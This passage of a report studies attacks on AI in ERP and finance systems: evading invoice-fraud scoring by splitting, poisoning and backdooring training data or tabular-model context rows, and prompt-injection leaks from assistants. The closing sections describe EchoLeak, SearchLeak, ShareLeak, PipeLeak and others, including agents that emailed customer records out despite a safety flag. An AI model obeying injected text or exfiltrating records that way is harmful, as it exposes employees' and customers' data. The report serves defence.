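In the last row, the software gives the model the supplier's total over 30 days instead of the amount of a single invoice. The second invoice already triggers the alert, because it brings the running total to €19,740, which scores 0.55. If the company has not yet paid the first invoice, it loses nothing.

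An attacker can also get around this total by sending one invoice every five weeks, so that the invoices are never added together. Splitting payments among several suppliers that share one bank account keeps each supplier's total small, so the software should also add up payments by bank account. The easiest way is probably to wait until the account change no longer counts as recent, since the full €39,480 then scores only 0.33. A longer window forces the attacker to wait longer, but it also raises the totals of honest suppliers and produces more false alerts.

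The three-way match also limits invoice splitting, because a purchase order for one machine, with one goods receipt, does not normally lead to four invoices. Attackers have more freedom with services and with purchases that have no purchase order.

### Journal entries made to blend in

People were splitting amounts to stay under limits long before machine learning. *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues, 2019) brought adversarial attacks into accounting and showed how a neural network could shape journal entries to mislead the software that auditors use to pick out suspicious ones. The attacker in the paper is one or more employees who can extract the company's journal entries and post new ones.

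The team used 307,457 journal entry lines from a full fiscal year in an SAP system, with eight fields per line, and 533,009 lines from a public simulation of mobile payments. They trained an adversarial autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each entry to a point on a two-dimensional map and to turn points back into entries. Training groups the points into clusters. On the SAP data, the clusters matched business processes such as automated payments, supplier invoices and material movements, and small moves within a cluster changed details such as the amount. A second network rates how typical each point is. The attacker looks for a point that produces the required fields and is rated as highly typical.

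One of the team's examples is an invoice posting of $47,632.45 in a company with a $25,000 approval limit. Five generated entries, each below the limit, replace it and add up to exactly the same amount. In the other example, a payment of $8,920 stands out because hardly anyone posts to its ledger account. Fifteen similar entries to that account make it look routine.

Schreyer and colleagues gave no detection rate, so their study shows that a network can produce plausible entries but not how often auditors would miss them. The first example also looks more like an illustration than typical output, because the five amounts are exactly 5%, 10%, 25%, 20% and 40% of the original. An ERP system normally keeps posted entries and only lets users reverse them, which makes it difficult to replace one unnoticed. The monthly reconciliation would expose the fifteen extra payments unless each had a matching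 line on a bank statement.

Researchers have since measured evasion much more in other kinds of tabular data than in ledgers. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted attacks from image recognition to fraud detection. They reported a perfect attack success rate in their experiments and a potentially serious threat to a production system. But only five of the 53 attack studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed focused on finance. The best available measurements come from card payments and consumer loans.

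### Attacks that keep the record valid

An amount that is easy to change may be tied to other fields. A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attacker raises the loan to $10,100 and leaves the instalment alone, the record is inconsistent and a simple check can reject it. Many published attacks ignore such rules, so finding few valid results after running one does not show that the model is safe.

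*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether that conclusion holds on four public datasets: real card payments with anonymised fields, online payments (IEEE-CIS), loans from Lending Club, and simulated card payments (Sparkov). The models are a neural network, XGBoost (a widely used method that combines many decision trees), and an ensemble that averages the scores of several models.

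Each test follows one of three protocols: the attack ignores all rules, the researchers filter out invalid records afterwards, or the attack itself obeys the rules. In the third, software repairs the record after every step of the attack, for example by recalculating the instalment. A stricter version of this protocol also freezes fields that an attacker could not change, such as credit-bureau data.

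The table gives the average number of valid records per run whose classification the attack changed, with the neural network as the target:

| Dataset | Invalid records filtered out afterwards | Rules built into the attack | Rules built in, other fields frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

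On the loan data, the unrestricted attack almost always broke the instalment formula, so the filter removed nearly all of its outputs. That removal rate reflects a crude attack and is very little evidence that the model is robust. Once the attack recalculated the instalment, its outputs stayed valid and the network still misclassified them.

Freezing fields raised the count because it made all of the changed classifications valid while leaving their total about the same. At the previous step, 73.2% of the changed classifications belonged to valid records, which implies about 2,830 changes in all. The invalid ones presumably disappeared because the attack could no longer break rules in data that a borrower does not control. The borrower still had enough influence through fields such as income, loan amount and term.

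The result was different on the IEEE-CIS dataset because the network relied heavily on fields outside the attacker's control. Without repair, the attack produced impossible values, such as a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and no successful attack survived the filter. Repairing the categories made 93.7 attacks valid, but freezing the fields the attacker couldn't control cut that number to 4.3.

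The 2,832.3 changed classifications may include good loans that the model newly marked as likely defaults, since a classification can change in either direction. They amount to only about a tenth of the loans in the test. The rule-aware protocol has no results for XGBoost alone, because the attack relies on gradients, which show how a small change in each input moves the score, and decision trees do not provide gradients. Many companies use tree models for this kind of data.

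For invoices, the IEEE-CIS result suggests that it makes sense to choose features mostly from the company's own records. A supplier controls what its invoice says, but not when the company last changed the supplier's bank account, which employee made the change or how the goods receipt compares with the order. An outside attacker can therefore manipulate fewer of the model's inputs, though an employee with the right permissions may be able to change the company's records too.

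### Rules learned from the data

The instalment formula is public, but many rules in a database are unwritten. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, built a system that finds such rules automatically and then attacks within them. It uses denial constraints, which state that certain conditions may never hold together for a pair of records. In an ERP system, a typical one would be that two different invoices never share both a supplier and an invoice number:

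not (supplier₁ = supplier₂ and invoice number₁ = invoice number₂)

The CaFA attack first searches sample data for constraints that hold in at least 99% of cases, so that a few typing errors do not hide a real constraint. It then changes a record in small steps until the model misclassifies it, keeping whole numbers whole and categories valid, and tries to change as few fields as possible. Finally, a program called a constraint solver adjusts some of the fields so that the record satisfies the learned constraints. The attacker needs a sample of the data and full knowledge of the target neural network. An employee with access to a ledger extract might have the sample, but an outsider normally has neither.

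Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on phishing websites, bank marketing and personal income, so none of the data came from a ledger. On the marketing data, 5,000 learned constraints accepted 88.3% of genuine records and rejected 75.1% of records in which the team had deliberately broken a known rule. An older method's 51,000 constraints rejected only 7.9% of the broken records. Earlier researchers had used the older kind of constraints and concluded that such rules protect models quite well. Under those same constraints, CaFA succeeded in 87.6% of cases on the phishing data, compared with 60% in the earlier work.

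The team also tried the attacks on 11 real phishing pages and altered up to about 55% of them so that they evaded the detector. On these pages, the learned constraints worked no better than simply changing fewer fields, because the search had missed some subtle dependencies. A company testing its own invoice model can use the validation checks already in its ERP system, including the three-way match, instead of guessing the rules.

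### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds records altered by an attack to the training data with their correct labels, so that a disguised fraud is still labeled as fraud. Input clipping, a much simpler method, replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit.

Zeng and colleagues compared the two under the strictest protocol. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks bad records above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad records in the data.

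| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov simulated payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

About 20% of the loans are bad, so a score of 0.105 is worse than random. The attack had pushed bad loans below good ones in the ranking, and adversarial training fully reversed this. Clipping had no effect on the loans and worsened results on the other two datasets. The attack moves each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely pushes values to the limits at which clipping applies. Clipping also probably discards useful information about extreme payments. The ensemble was not a safe alternative, since it scored 0.108 on the loans and below 0.1 on the other two datasets.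 On the anonymised card data, results varied too much between runs to rank the methods.

These small changes also differ from invoice splitting, which cuts an amount to a quarter and creates new records. Adversarial training helps mainly against attacks like those in the training data, so a company that wants protection against splitting has to include split invoices in that data.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) came closer to this problem. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and they had data on about 34 million real online card payments. Their attacks change the original fields and then update the totals that depend on them. Changing a total directly could produce a number that no real set of payments would give. If €1,200 has been spent on a card in the past hour and the attacker lowers the latest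 payment from €100 to €50, the total becomes €1,150.

Fraud experts estimated how costly each change would be for a criminal. Faking a location was cheap, while switching to another stolen card was expensive but very effective because the payment history starts over. An invoice fraudster can also reset the payment history by using a new supplier record. The company can limit this effect by linking supplier records that share a tax number, address or bank account.

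Adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks and a total loss under the most aggressive ones, but it reduced performance on ordinary payments by 4% to 7%. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how many attackers adapt their transactions to evade detection, which few companies know.

The type of detection model also affects how many frauds pass. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a card thief who learns by trial and error which payments go through. In one setting, the thief could choose details such as the amount but could neither see nor change the totals for the customer and the payment terminal. Against a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, 24% of the first 300 frauds and 28% of the first 4,000 passed. Against a neural network, the figures were 80% and 97%. Both models had caught just over 80% of frauds in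 ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the difference.

Hidden totals protect an ERP system less than they protect a card company, because a supplier knows its own invoice history. But nobody can send one customer 4,000 false invoices to find out which ones pass. A supplier can still learn from a few attempts, so a company should avoid telling it what triggered a review, such as the amount or the date.

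### Few tests on real ledgers

Companies do not publish their ledgers, so public tests rarely use data from a real ERP system. FraudBench and CaFA used none, and the SAP extract from 2019 is not public. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026) used synthetic entries and warns that its results may not carry over to real ones. It notes that the synthetic amounts, users and accounts vary less than real ones, and that people who commit fraud often make their entries resemble normal bookings.

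*Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) uses real data. DATEV, a German provider of accounting software, supplied four anonymised client ledgers with 3,461 to 279,975 postings each. The team altered 1.5% of the postings in five ways and checked which of these were among the 100 highest-scoring postings. They did not adapt the alterations to the detectors, so the study does not measure evasion, but it shows what an attacker could hide without much effort.

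On the largest ledger, three detectors filled 98 of their top 100 places with altered postings, but on average at least 95.8 of those 98 were postings to an account that nobody had used before. The same detectors missed nearly all postings in which the new account was on the other side of the entry. This happened because the prepared data had a separate column for each ordinary account but represented most accounts on the other side only by how often they occurred.

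Gronewald and colleagues also used a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries. It contains 20 payments that clear an unrelated transaction, which looks harmless in any single row. The detector with the most hits in its top 1,000 entries ranked the first of these payments at position 4,641. Even a model trained on the correct labels had none of them in its top 1,000. A simple comparison of each clearing entry with the entry it cleared ranked all 20 in the top 1,000.

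Invoice splitting is hard to detect because each record looks normal and only the connection between records is suspicious. A company can test its model without an elaborate attack by taking past invoices that the model flagged, splitting or delaying them in ways that the company's purchasing rules allow, and counting how many alerts remain.

Models that receive example rows with each request, such as SAP's model for tables, need separate tests. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested evasion on models of this type but assumed an attacker could change every field kept in the data, so its results do not show what a supplier who controls only a few fields could do. It also tested attacks on the example rows, which can change a model's output for later transactions.

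## Corrupting the examples that models learn from

One successful poisoning attack can affect many later transactions, whereas an evasion attack has to work again for every new invoice. To poison a model, an attacker needs a way to get false examples into the data it learns from. ERP systems offer several ways because vendors design their models to learn from a company's everyday work.

### Where ERP models get their examples

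Old postings are one large source of training examples. SAP Cash Application, for instance, matches incoming payments with open invoices. According to SAP's *Extending Contract Accounting with Artificial Intelligence*, the version for contract accounting is trained on past bank statements, receivables and the matches between them. SAP retrains the model regularly so that it follows changes in behaviour. SAP says the software can clear a payment automatically if the model's confidence is above a level the company has set, the invoices are still open and the match satisfies all other clearing rules.

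An accountant who has stolen one customer's payment can hide the theft by booking the next customer's payment against the first customer's invoice, a fraud called lapping. If enough of these matches stay in the history, a model retrained on it may start to propose similar ones, unless another rule forbids matching one customer's payment to another's invoice.

Software that reads documents can learn from clerks much faster. SAP Document AI's Instant Learning function puts documents that a clerk has already reviewed into the language model's prompt as examples. In a demonstration by SAP, a single correction was enough for the software to read the same layout properly the next time. In Oracle's *Adaptive Learning for Entire Invoice and Supplier Corrections*, a clerk's correction shows the software where to find a missing field on later invoices from the same supplier, including the payment terms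 and the supplier's tax number. If the clerk points to the wrong place, by mistake or on purpose, the error can recur on every later invoice with that layout.

Such an error may also stop reaching the people who could notice it. In a reference design from SAP, documents go through automatically if the model's confidence in every field is above a threshold, typically 90% for critical fields. Clerks see only the rest, and their corrections improve later readings. If the model has learned a wrong reading and repeats it with high confidence, the document will not go to a clerk.

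Suppliers design the documents that clerks correct, so they can influence the training examples without setting the labels themselves. SAP says the invoice reader in Ariba, its purchasing software, learns from each correction. A supplier could use a confusing layout until clerks have taught the software to take the total from a particular box, and then print a higher number there than in the visible sum. The three-way match should catch this wherever there is a purchase order. Customers of SAP Document AI can also choose to let SAP use their confirmed documents to improve the product. If they do, a bad example might affect more than one company.

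Question-answering assistants usually get their company knowledge from a document store. In the setup SAP describes, software searches stored documents, such as company policies and user-defined rules, before it passes the prompt to the language model. Anyone who can save a file in the store can add a false policy, for example that suppliers may change their bank account by email. The file needs no hidden instructions, and it can mislead everyone who asks about the subject until somebody deletes it.

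### Wrong labels, triggers and skewed samples

A labelled example is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is the record and *y* its label, here 1 for fraud and 0 for honest. Attackers can corrupt a set of such pairs in three ways:

- Label flipping keeps the record and reverses the label, so that (*x*, 1) becomes (*x*, 0).
- A backdoor adds an unusual mark *t*, the trigger, to some records and gives them all the label the attacker wants. The model learns to connect *t* with that label. Later the attacker adds *t* to a fraudulent record, while records without it get normal scores. On invoices, the trigger might be a freight charge of exactly €17.17.
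- Skewed selection changes neither records nor labels. The attacker only influences which genuine examples the model sees, or how many of each kind.

In the invented scoring model, a changed bank account adds 1.5 to *z*, which gives the €48,200 invoice a score of 0.73 and sends it to a reviewer. Without that weight, *z* would be −0.51, so retraining on corrupted examples must push the weight from 1.5 to below 0.51 before the invoice passes.

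Suppose the training data contain 30 otherwise similar invoices with a changed account, of which 10 were fraudulent. In a simple model like this one, the weight moves with the logarithm of the odds of fraud in that group, if everything else stays the same:

| What the attacker does | Labelled fraud | Labelled honest | Weight | Score of the €48,200 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 20 | 1.50 | 0.73 |
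| Relabels 6 frauds as honest | 4 | 26 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Gets 40 more honest invoices approved | 10 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Relabelling six old frauds requires access to the case records that supply the labels, which a fraud reviewer or the administrator of the training data may have. Obtaining the 40 approvals requires less access. If the software treats an account as changed for several weeks after an update, a supplier can switch banks once, confirm the new account by phone and send 40 small, genuine bills. Reviewers correctly approve them all, and the retrained model gives less weight to changed accounts in general. However, small bills are not much like one for €48,200, and a model built from decision trees could learn that changed accounts are harmless only when the amount is small.

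The outsider in the supplier's mailbox can't approve anything and may lose access within days, but still benefits if the first fraud succeeds. A reviewer who believes the forged email and approves the invoice also labels it "honest", and that false label stays in the data until the real supplier complains. Companies make this worse if they count every unreviewed invoice as honest, because each fraud the model misses then becomes a training example that makes it more likely to miss the next one.

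### Models that read their examples at the moment of prediction

An attacker who poisons an ordinary scoring model has to wait until the company retrains it. Tabular foundation models remove this wait. Their developers train them in advance on many tables, and the customer then supplies labelled rows, called the context, together with the row to be predicted.

SAP-RPT-1 belongs to this class. The user sends a table in which most rows are complete and puts a placeholder in each cell that the model should fill. SAP recommends 500 to 2,000 complete rows for the small version and 4,000 to 8,000 for the large one, and lists cost centres and payment terms among the values it can predict. According to its model card (SAP, 2026), the later SAP-RPT-1.5 receives the complete rows and the rows to be filled together, with no separate training step for the customer's task. In September, SAP (2026) began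 to offer TabPFN-3.5 Plus, a model of the same class from Prior Labs, a company it had bought in July. Suggested uses include predicting payment delays and supplier risk.

Anyone who can write to the source of the context can therefore change the next prediction without altering the model. According to SAP's documentation, the API for its test site can fetch the context rows from a CSV file at a web address each time someone requests a prediction. An exported CSV file may lack the validation checks and change history that an invoice table has inside the ERP system.

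*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested all three kinds of corruption on TabPFN-2.5 and another model of this class, TabICL. In each test, the models used 2,000 labelled rows of network traffic to classify other rows as attacks or harmless. On the first of two datasets, ten rows with a trigger and a false label made TabPFN-2.5 classify 95.9% of triggered attacks as harmless, and TabICL 99.7%. On the second, the figures were 100% for TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% for TabICL.

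The other two methods did much less damage. These are the accuracy figures on the first dataset:

| Change to the labelled rows | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% label flipping | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 10% label flipping | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 20% label flipping | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| 20% genuine rows chosen because they lie close to the other class | 99.6% | 99.7% |

TabICL's 88.2% is an average over five runs that varied considerably. Choosing genuine, correctly labelled rows caused no systematic loss, but the researchers tried only one way of choosing them and always took equal numbers from both classes. The supplier with 40 honest bills adds examples to only one class, so this result is weak evidence about that case.

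The backdoor figures probably overstate the risk to invoices. The strongest trigger set several features to ten standard deviations from the average, and a simple range check would reject many such values in an ERP system. The study also reports that the backdoor never worked on XGBoost, but the researchers had trained that model without the poisoned rows.

### One false row in the right place

An attacker who knows the exact transaction in advance needs no trigger. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, copied the row to be predicted, gave the copy the wrong label and put it in the context in place of another row. The tests covered TabICL and TabPFN-3.5 on 30 public datasets, with at most 2,400 rows of context. The table shows how many of the originally correct predictions became wrong:

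| False copies in the context | TabICL | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

Copies with the correct label had almost no such effect, so the false label caused the errors. On the credit card data, one false copy changed 55% of TabICL's predictions and 63% of TabPFN's, and three changed all of them. At most five of the 30 credit card targets belonged to the rare class, so this result mostly shows that an attacker can make ordinary payments look suspicious.

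TabPFN's last step explains why a single row has so much influence. The model gives every context row a weight *a*ⱼ, depending on how relevant the row is to the one it has to predict. The weights add up to 1, and the probability of a label is the total weight of the rows that carry it:

*p*(honest) = sum of *a*ⱼ over all rows labelled honest

In the predictions that one false copy changed, the copy received 31% of the weight on average. Adding it also raised the weight of the genuine rows with the same label from 11% to 45%, so together they held most of the weight. Three copies held 72% on their own.

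Scattered false labels do far less harm than corruption aimed at a chosen prediction. In the network-traffic tests, flipping 10% of the labels lowered each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Alparslan changed a chosen prediction more than half the time by corrupting one row out of as many as 2,400.

Ordinary models can have this weakness too. Alparslan trained three of them on the same poisoned data, and one false copy changed 98.7% of the predictions of a random forest, 52% for CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, and 1.8% for logistic regression. The random forest is probably so vulnerable because each of its trees learns from a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time, and a fully grown tree reproduces the label of any row in its sample. Logistic regression fits one formula to all the data, so a single row barely changes it. The invented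 invoice model also works this way, so the attacker needed several changed labels or dozens of approvals.

With a table model, an employee could change the examples in minutes to help the €48,200 invoice pass. The employee would need to know the values the model will receive and be able to add three rows with the same values and the label "honest". A rule against duplicate invoice numbers would not prevent this. A scoring model has little use for the invoice number, so the copies can have different numbers and still be identical in every column the model reads. After the prediction, the employee could delete the rows. The outsider wrote the invoice and so knows most of the values, but normally cannot add labelled rows.

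The attack's success also depends on how the software picks the context. According to SAP, the test site's interface accepts up to 100,000 labelled rows for SAP-RPT-1.6 but passes at most 2,048 to the model. If it picked them at random, each false row would have about a 2% chance of reaching the model, and an attacker with three copies would usually fail. By default, however, large requests go to a service that selects the context, and for live use SAP recommends a workflow that picks the most relevant rows for each prediction. This improves accuracy, but an exact copy would rank among the most relevant rows. There would then be fewer genuine rows to counteract it, but they would be the most similar ones, and Alparslan did not measure the net effect. Neither study tested SAP-RPT, so the size of the effect on SAP's model is unknown.

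### Tracing and undoing false examples

Companies can start by recording the origin of every example: who entered the transaction, who labelled it and when, and whether a person chose the label or the software marked the invoice as honest by default. If a clerk turns out to be dishonest, the company can then find and remove all of that clerk's labels. The record won't expose the clerk, because a false label from an authorised person still has a valid origin. But it may discourage some people from entering false labels, and it allows the company to limit who can write to the tables and exports that feed a model.

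For table models, the company also has to save the context used for each prediction, or enough to reconstruct it. Otherwise an attacker can delete the false rows and leave nothing to investigate. SAP-RPT 1.5 and later can help by returning the context rows that most influenced a prediction. In Alparslan's tests on TabPFN, when a single false copy changed a prediction, that copy had the largest weight of any row 83% of the time, so a list of the top few rows might well include it. SAP cautions that these rows are a useful signal but don't prove what caused the prediction.

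Alparslan tested a defence in which ordinary code looks for context rows that match the new row in every feature before each prediction. The check found every false copy and raised an alarm for 2% of rows when there was no attack. A company with many identical monthly bills would get more alarms, but it could limit them to duplicates that are new or whose labels differ from those of other rows. A slightly altered copy would escape the check but might still be close enough to change the prediction.

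Delaying the use of new labels gives the company time to find out whether they are right. In the running example, the company learns of the theft only weeks after payment. If an approval counts as an example only after that period has passed, most such frauds will have come to light before the model learns from them. The delay also stops an employee from influencing the model by adding rows just before a known invoice arrives. However, the model also adapts more slowly to legitimate changes, such as a new supplier's normal pattern. For document layouts, where Instant Learning saves clerks work, a company might accept corrections to harmless fields at once and hold back those that affect amounts, payment terms or bank details.

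Held-out trusted data are examples that the company uses only for testing, so the model never learns from them. SAP advises customers to set such data aside when they evaluate a new use. If the test rows come from the same table as the context, they may contain the same false labels. It is safer to build the test set from cases that someone has verified independently, for example by calling the supplier, and to prevent anyone who labels daily transactions from editing it.

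A company that looks only at average performance can miss a targeted attack, even with a clean test set. In Alparslan's tests, the false copies changed the models' performance on all other rows by at most 0.001 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, both models still classified at least 99.8% of normal rows correctly when a fifth of the context on the first dataset carried the backdoor. The average did fall for TabICL under 20% label flipping, so it can reveal crude or accidental damage. To find anything subtler, the company needs separate results for the cases that matter most, such as large invoices with a changed bank account. A backdoor would still go unnoticed unless a test case contained the trigger.

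Comparing a retrained model with its predecessor is probably the best check for gradual poisoning. The company runs both models on the same recent invoices and reviews those that only the old one flags, starting with the largest amounts. In the invented example, the drop from 0.73 to 0.47 would put an invoice like the one for €48,200 among them. An attacker could make each change small by spreading the false approvals over many retraining rounds, so it makes sense to keep a much older version for comparison as well.

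If the comparison shows a problem, the company can go back to the earlier model, provided it has kept that model and its training data. It also has to remove the false examples, or the next training run will bring the flaw back. With a table model such as SAP-RPT, the false rows never changed the model itself, so the company has to restore the table to an earlier state instead of reinstalling an older version of the model. In either case, it should then rescore the invoices approved since the first false example, because some of the money may still be recoverable.

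## How assistants and models disclose confidential records

A company can't undo the disclosure of a salary list the way it can restore a poisoned table. Disclosure also leaves the records unchanged, so controls on payments and postings won't detect it. An attacker only needs to get an assistant to reveal what it can already read, or to give a few harmless-looking answers that let the attacker work out the rest.

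### A payroll question from login to answer

A warehouse manager might ask an HR assistant how much overtime pay the team received in October. Because the manager has logged in, the application can identify them and pass that identity on. The model then selects the data to retrieve. For a question about policy, it searches an index of documents. For a figure, it calls a predefined function in the ERP system or writes a database query. Some account runs that request, and the resulting rows go into the model's context window. The model then writes an answer, which a web page displays.

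The software should check the user's permissions when it fetches the rows. Once another team's pay data is in the context window, only the model's training and instructions keep it out of the answer, and a persistent user may get around both.

The check often fails because of the account that runs the request. Many assistants connect to company systems through one service account, which avoids setting up a separate connection for every employee. That account needs access to whatever any user might ask for, so it can read everyone's pay. When a warehouse manager asks for pay records, the database checks the service account's permissions, not the manager's, and returns them. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows this risk in a test agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without programming. A simple prompt injection got the agent to leak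 credit card details and book a trip for $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the weakness to overly broad permissions and ambiguous actions.

Search indexes can also expose documents to people who aren't allowed to open them. To make documents searchable, software copies them, splits them into passages and stores each passage with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The original file has a list of people who may open it, but the copied passages have one only if the indexing software copies that too and keeps it up to date. If HR saves a bonus spreadsheet in an open folder on Monday and restricts access on Tuesday, the index may still treat the passages as open to everyone. An assistant can then retrieve them for any employee who asks about bonuses, though few would have found the file by browsing.

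Generated queries can bypass checks that the application normally makes. In many business systems, the payroll screen limits what a manager sees, while the database table underneath contains everybody. A model that queries the table directly has to add the limit itself:

```
SELECT SUM(overtime_pay) FROM payroll
WHERE month = '2026-10' AND manager_id = 4711
```

If the query omits the last condition, the manager gets the overtime pay of the whole company, or another team's if the condition contains a different number. Both queries are valid, so the database reports no error. Row-level permissions in the database itself would prevent this, though a total can still reveal one person's pay if a cost centre has only one employee.

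Some systems check permissions later, as Workday's Financial Audit Agent does when a user opens the documents it has gathered. This works for whole documents, which the software can withhold one by one. It would be much harder for a written summary, because a single sentence may draw on six documents when the user has permission to open only four.

### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

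Even when permissions are perfect, an outsider without a login can steal records by getting an employee's assistant to read them. The theft requires three things at once: the outsider's text must reach the assistant, the assistant must have access to private data, and there must be a way to send that data out. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If any of the three is missing, the outsider gets no data, although planted text can still do other damage, such as changing a record.

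An assistant that can send emails has an outbound channel, but one that only displays answers may have one too, and it is easy to overlook. To show a picture on a web page, the browser requests it from a web address, which can contain text. If an attacker gets the assistant to include a picture whose address points to the attacker's server and ends in somebody's salary, the browser sends the salary to that server without the employee clicking on anything.

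The table shows how four attacks combined the three ingredients. Researchers demonstrated the attacks on Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot Studio and Agentforce, Salesforce's software for sales and service agents. The researchers found none of them in a payroll product.

| Attack | Untrusted input | Data within reach | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | An email | Chat history, and the mail and files that the assistant retrieved | Picture address, passed on by Microsoft Teams |
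| SearchLeak (2026) | A link to the assistant's own search page | The user's mail, calendar and indexed company files | Picture address, passed on by Bing |
| ShareLeak (2026) | A comment field in a form | Customers' names, addresses and phone numbers | Email |
| PipeLeak (2026) | A public sales enquiry form | Sales enquiries from other people, in bulk | Email |

### Two routes through the same assistant

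EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw that let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how his team at Aim Labs exploited it with one email. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection let it through. It also repeated the instructions under headings about onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, so that many different queries, such as an employee's question about parental leave, could lead Copilot to retrieve the email and set off the attack.

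The attacker instructed Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The page also had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service fetched any address it received, including the attacker's.

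Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and that no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, four months after Aim Labs reported it. They also describe changes to Copilot that strip such links and pictures from incoming outside content, and options to keep outside messages out of its context in some situations. Those options address the cause more directly, because without them Copilot still reads strangers' text alongside private files, but they also stop Copilot from using outside messages that an employee may need.

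A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another attack on the same product. The web address of Copilot's search page could include a search query, and Copilot followed instructions in that query as if the employee had typed them. The employee had to click a link once, but the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to block it. Microsoft made pictures in the answer harmless only after the model had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it and had already requested the picture. The request went to Bing, a permitted site, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address.

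In the demonstration, Varonis extracted the title of an email that contained a security code, and it mentions employee salaries only as an example of what an attacker might reach. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) as critical and patched it, but Varonis does not say which of the three weaknesses the patch removed. If Microsoft fixed only the search link or the late clean-up, Bing could still pass on data in a future attack. The risk is real because Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025, so closing the route through Teams had left a very similar one open.

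*ReLeak* (Simonovich, December 2026) presents three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three start with prompt injection and need no click from the user.

### Forms that open the customer database

The ShareLeak and PipeLeak attacks began with forms, much like those on a supplier portal or job application page. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how the security firm Capsule wrote instructions into the comment field of a SharePoint form. A Copilot Studio agent that processed the form then looked up customer records in connected lists and emailed them to an outside address. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data. According to Claw Times, a separate data loss filter did not trigger because the agent sent the email through a normal Outlook function that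 it was allowed to use.

Microsoft patched ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) in January 2026 without customers having to do anything. Claw Times says the patch did not hold, citing the ignored warning from Capsule's test. CSO Online presents that warning as part of the original finding, so the warning does not show that the attack still worked after January. The patch did not remove the general weakness to prompt injection.

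In PipeLeak, the instructions came through a public form for potential customers. When an employee asked an Agentforce agent to look at the new enquiry, the agent also retrieved many others and emailed them out. Capsule found no limit on the amount of data the agent would send. Salesforce first said that the email route depended on the customer's configuration and pointed to an optional setting that requires human confirmation. According to Claw Times, it later fixed the specific scenario and turned on confirmation by default for actions that send email. Capsule had objected that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. This may be true in sales, where agents constantly email people outside the company, but a payroll assistant seldom has a good reason to do so, so confirmation would rarely interrupt its work.

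Researchers have stolen data from Salesforce's Agentforce through sales enquiry forms at least three times in about a year, each time through a different outbound channel. In ForcedLeak, disclosed in September 2025, the agent put customers' email addresses in the web address of an image. The image was on a domain that Salesforce still permitted but that had expired, so the researchers could register it. Salesforce then restricted agents to a list of trusted addresses. PipeLeak avoided that list by using email. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), published in September 2026, describes SalesBleed, which used the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. A computer looks up a site's name before contacting the site, and that lookup can carry data to an attacker who runs the directory for the name. The attack extracted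 company names and deal sizes. Salesforce closed this gap on 18 August, about two months after the security firm Zenity reported it.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* had earlier shown that an agent can disclose confidential records in an ordinary email reply. It describes a replica of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio. The agent reacted to every email in its inbox, and one message made it send dozens of complete customer records to the sender. Microsoft fixed the flaw within about two months, but Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a filter for malicious prompts, and injection remained possible.

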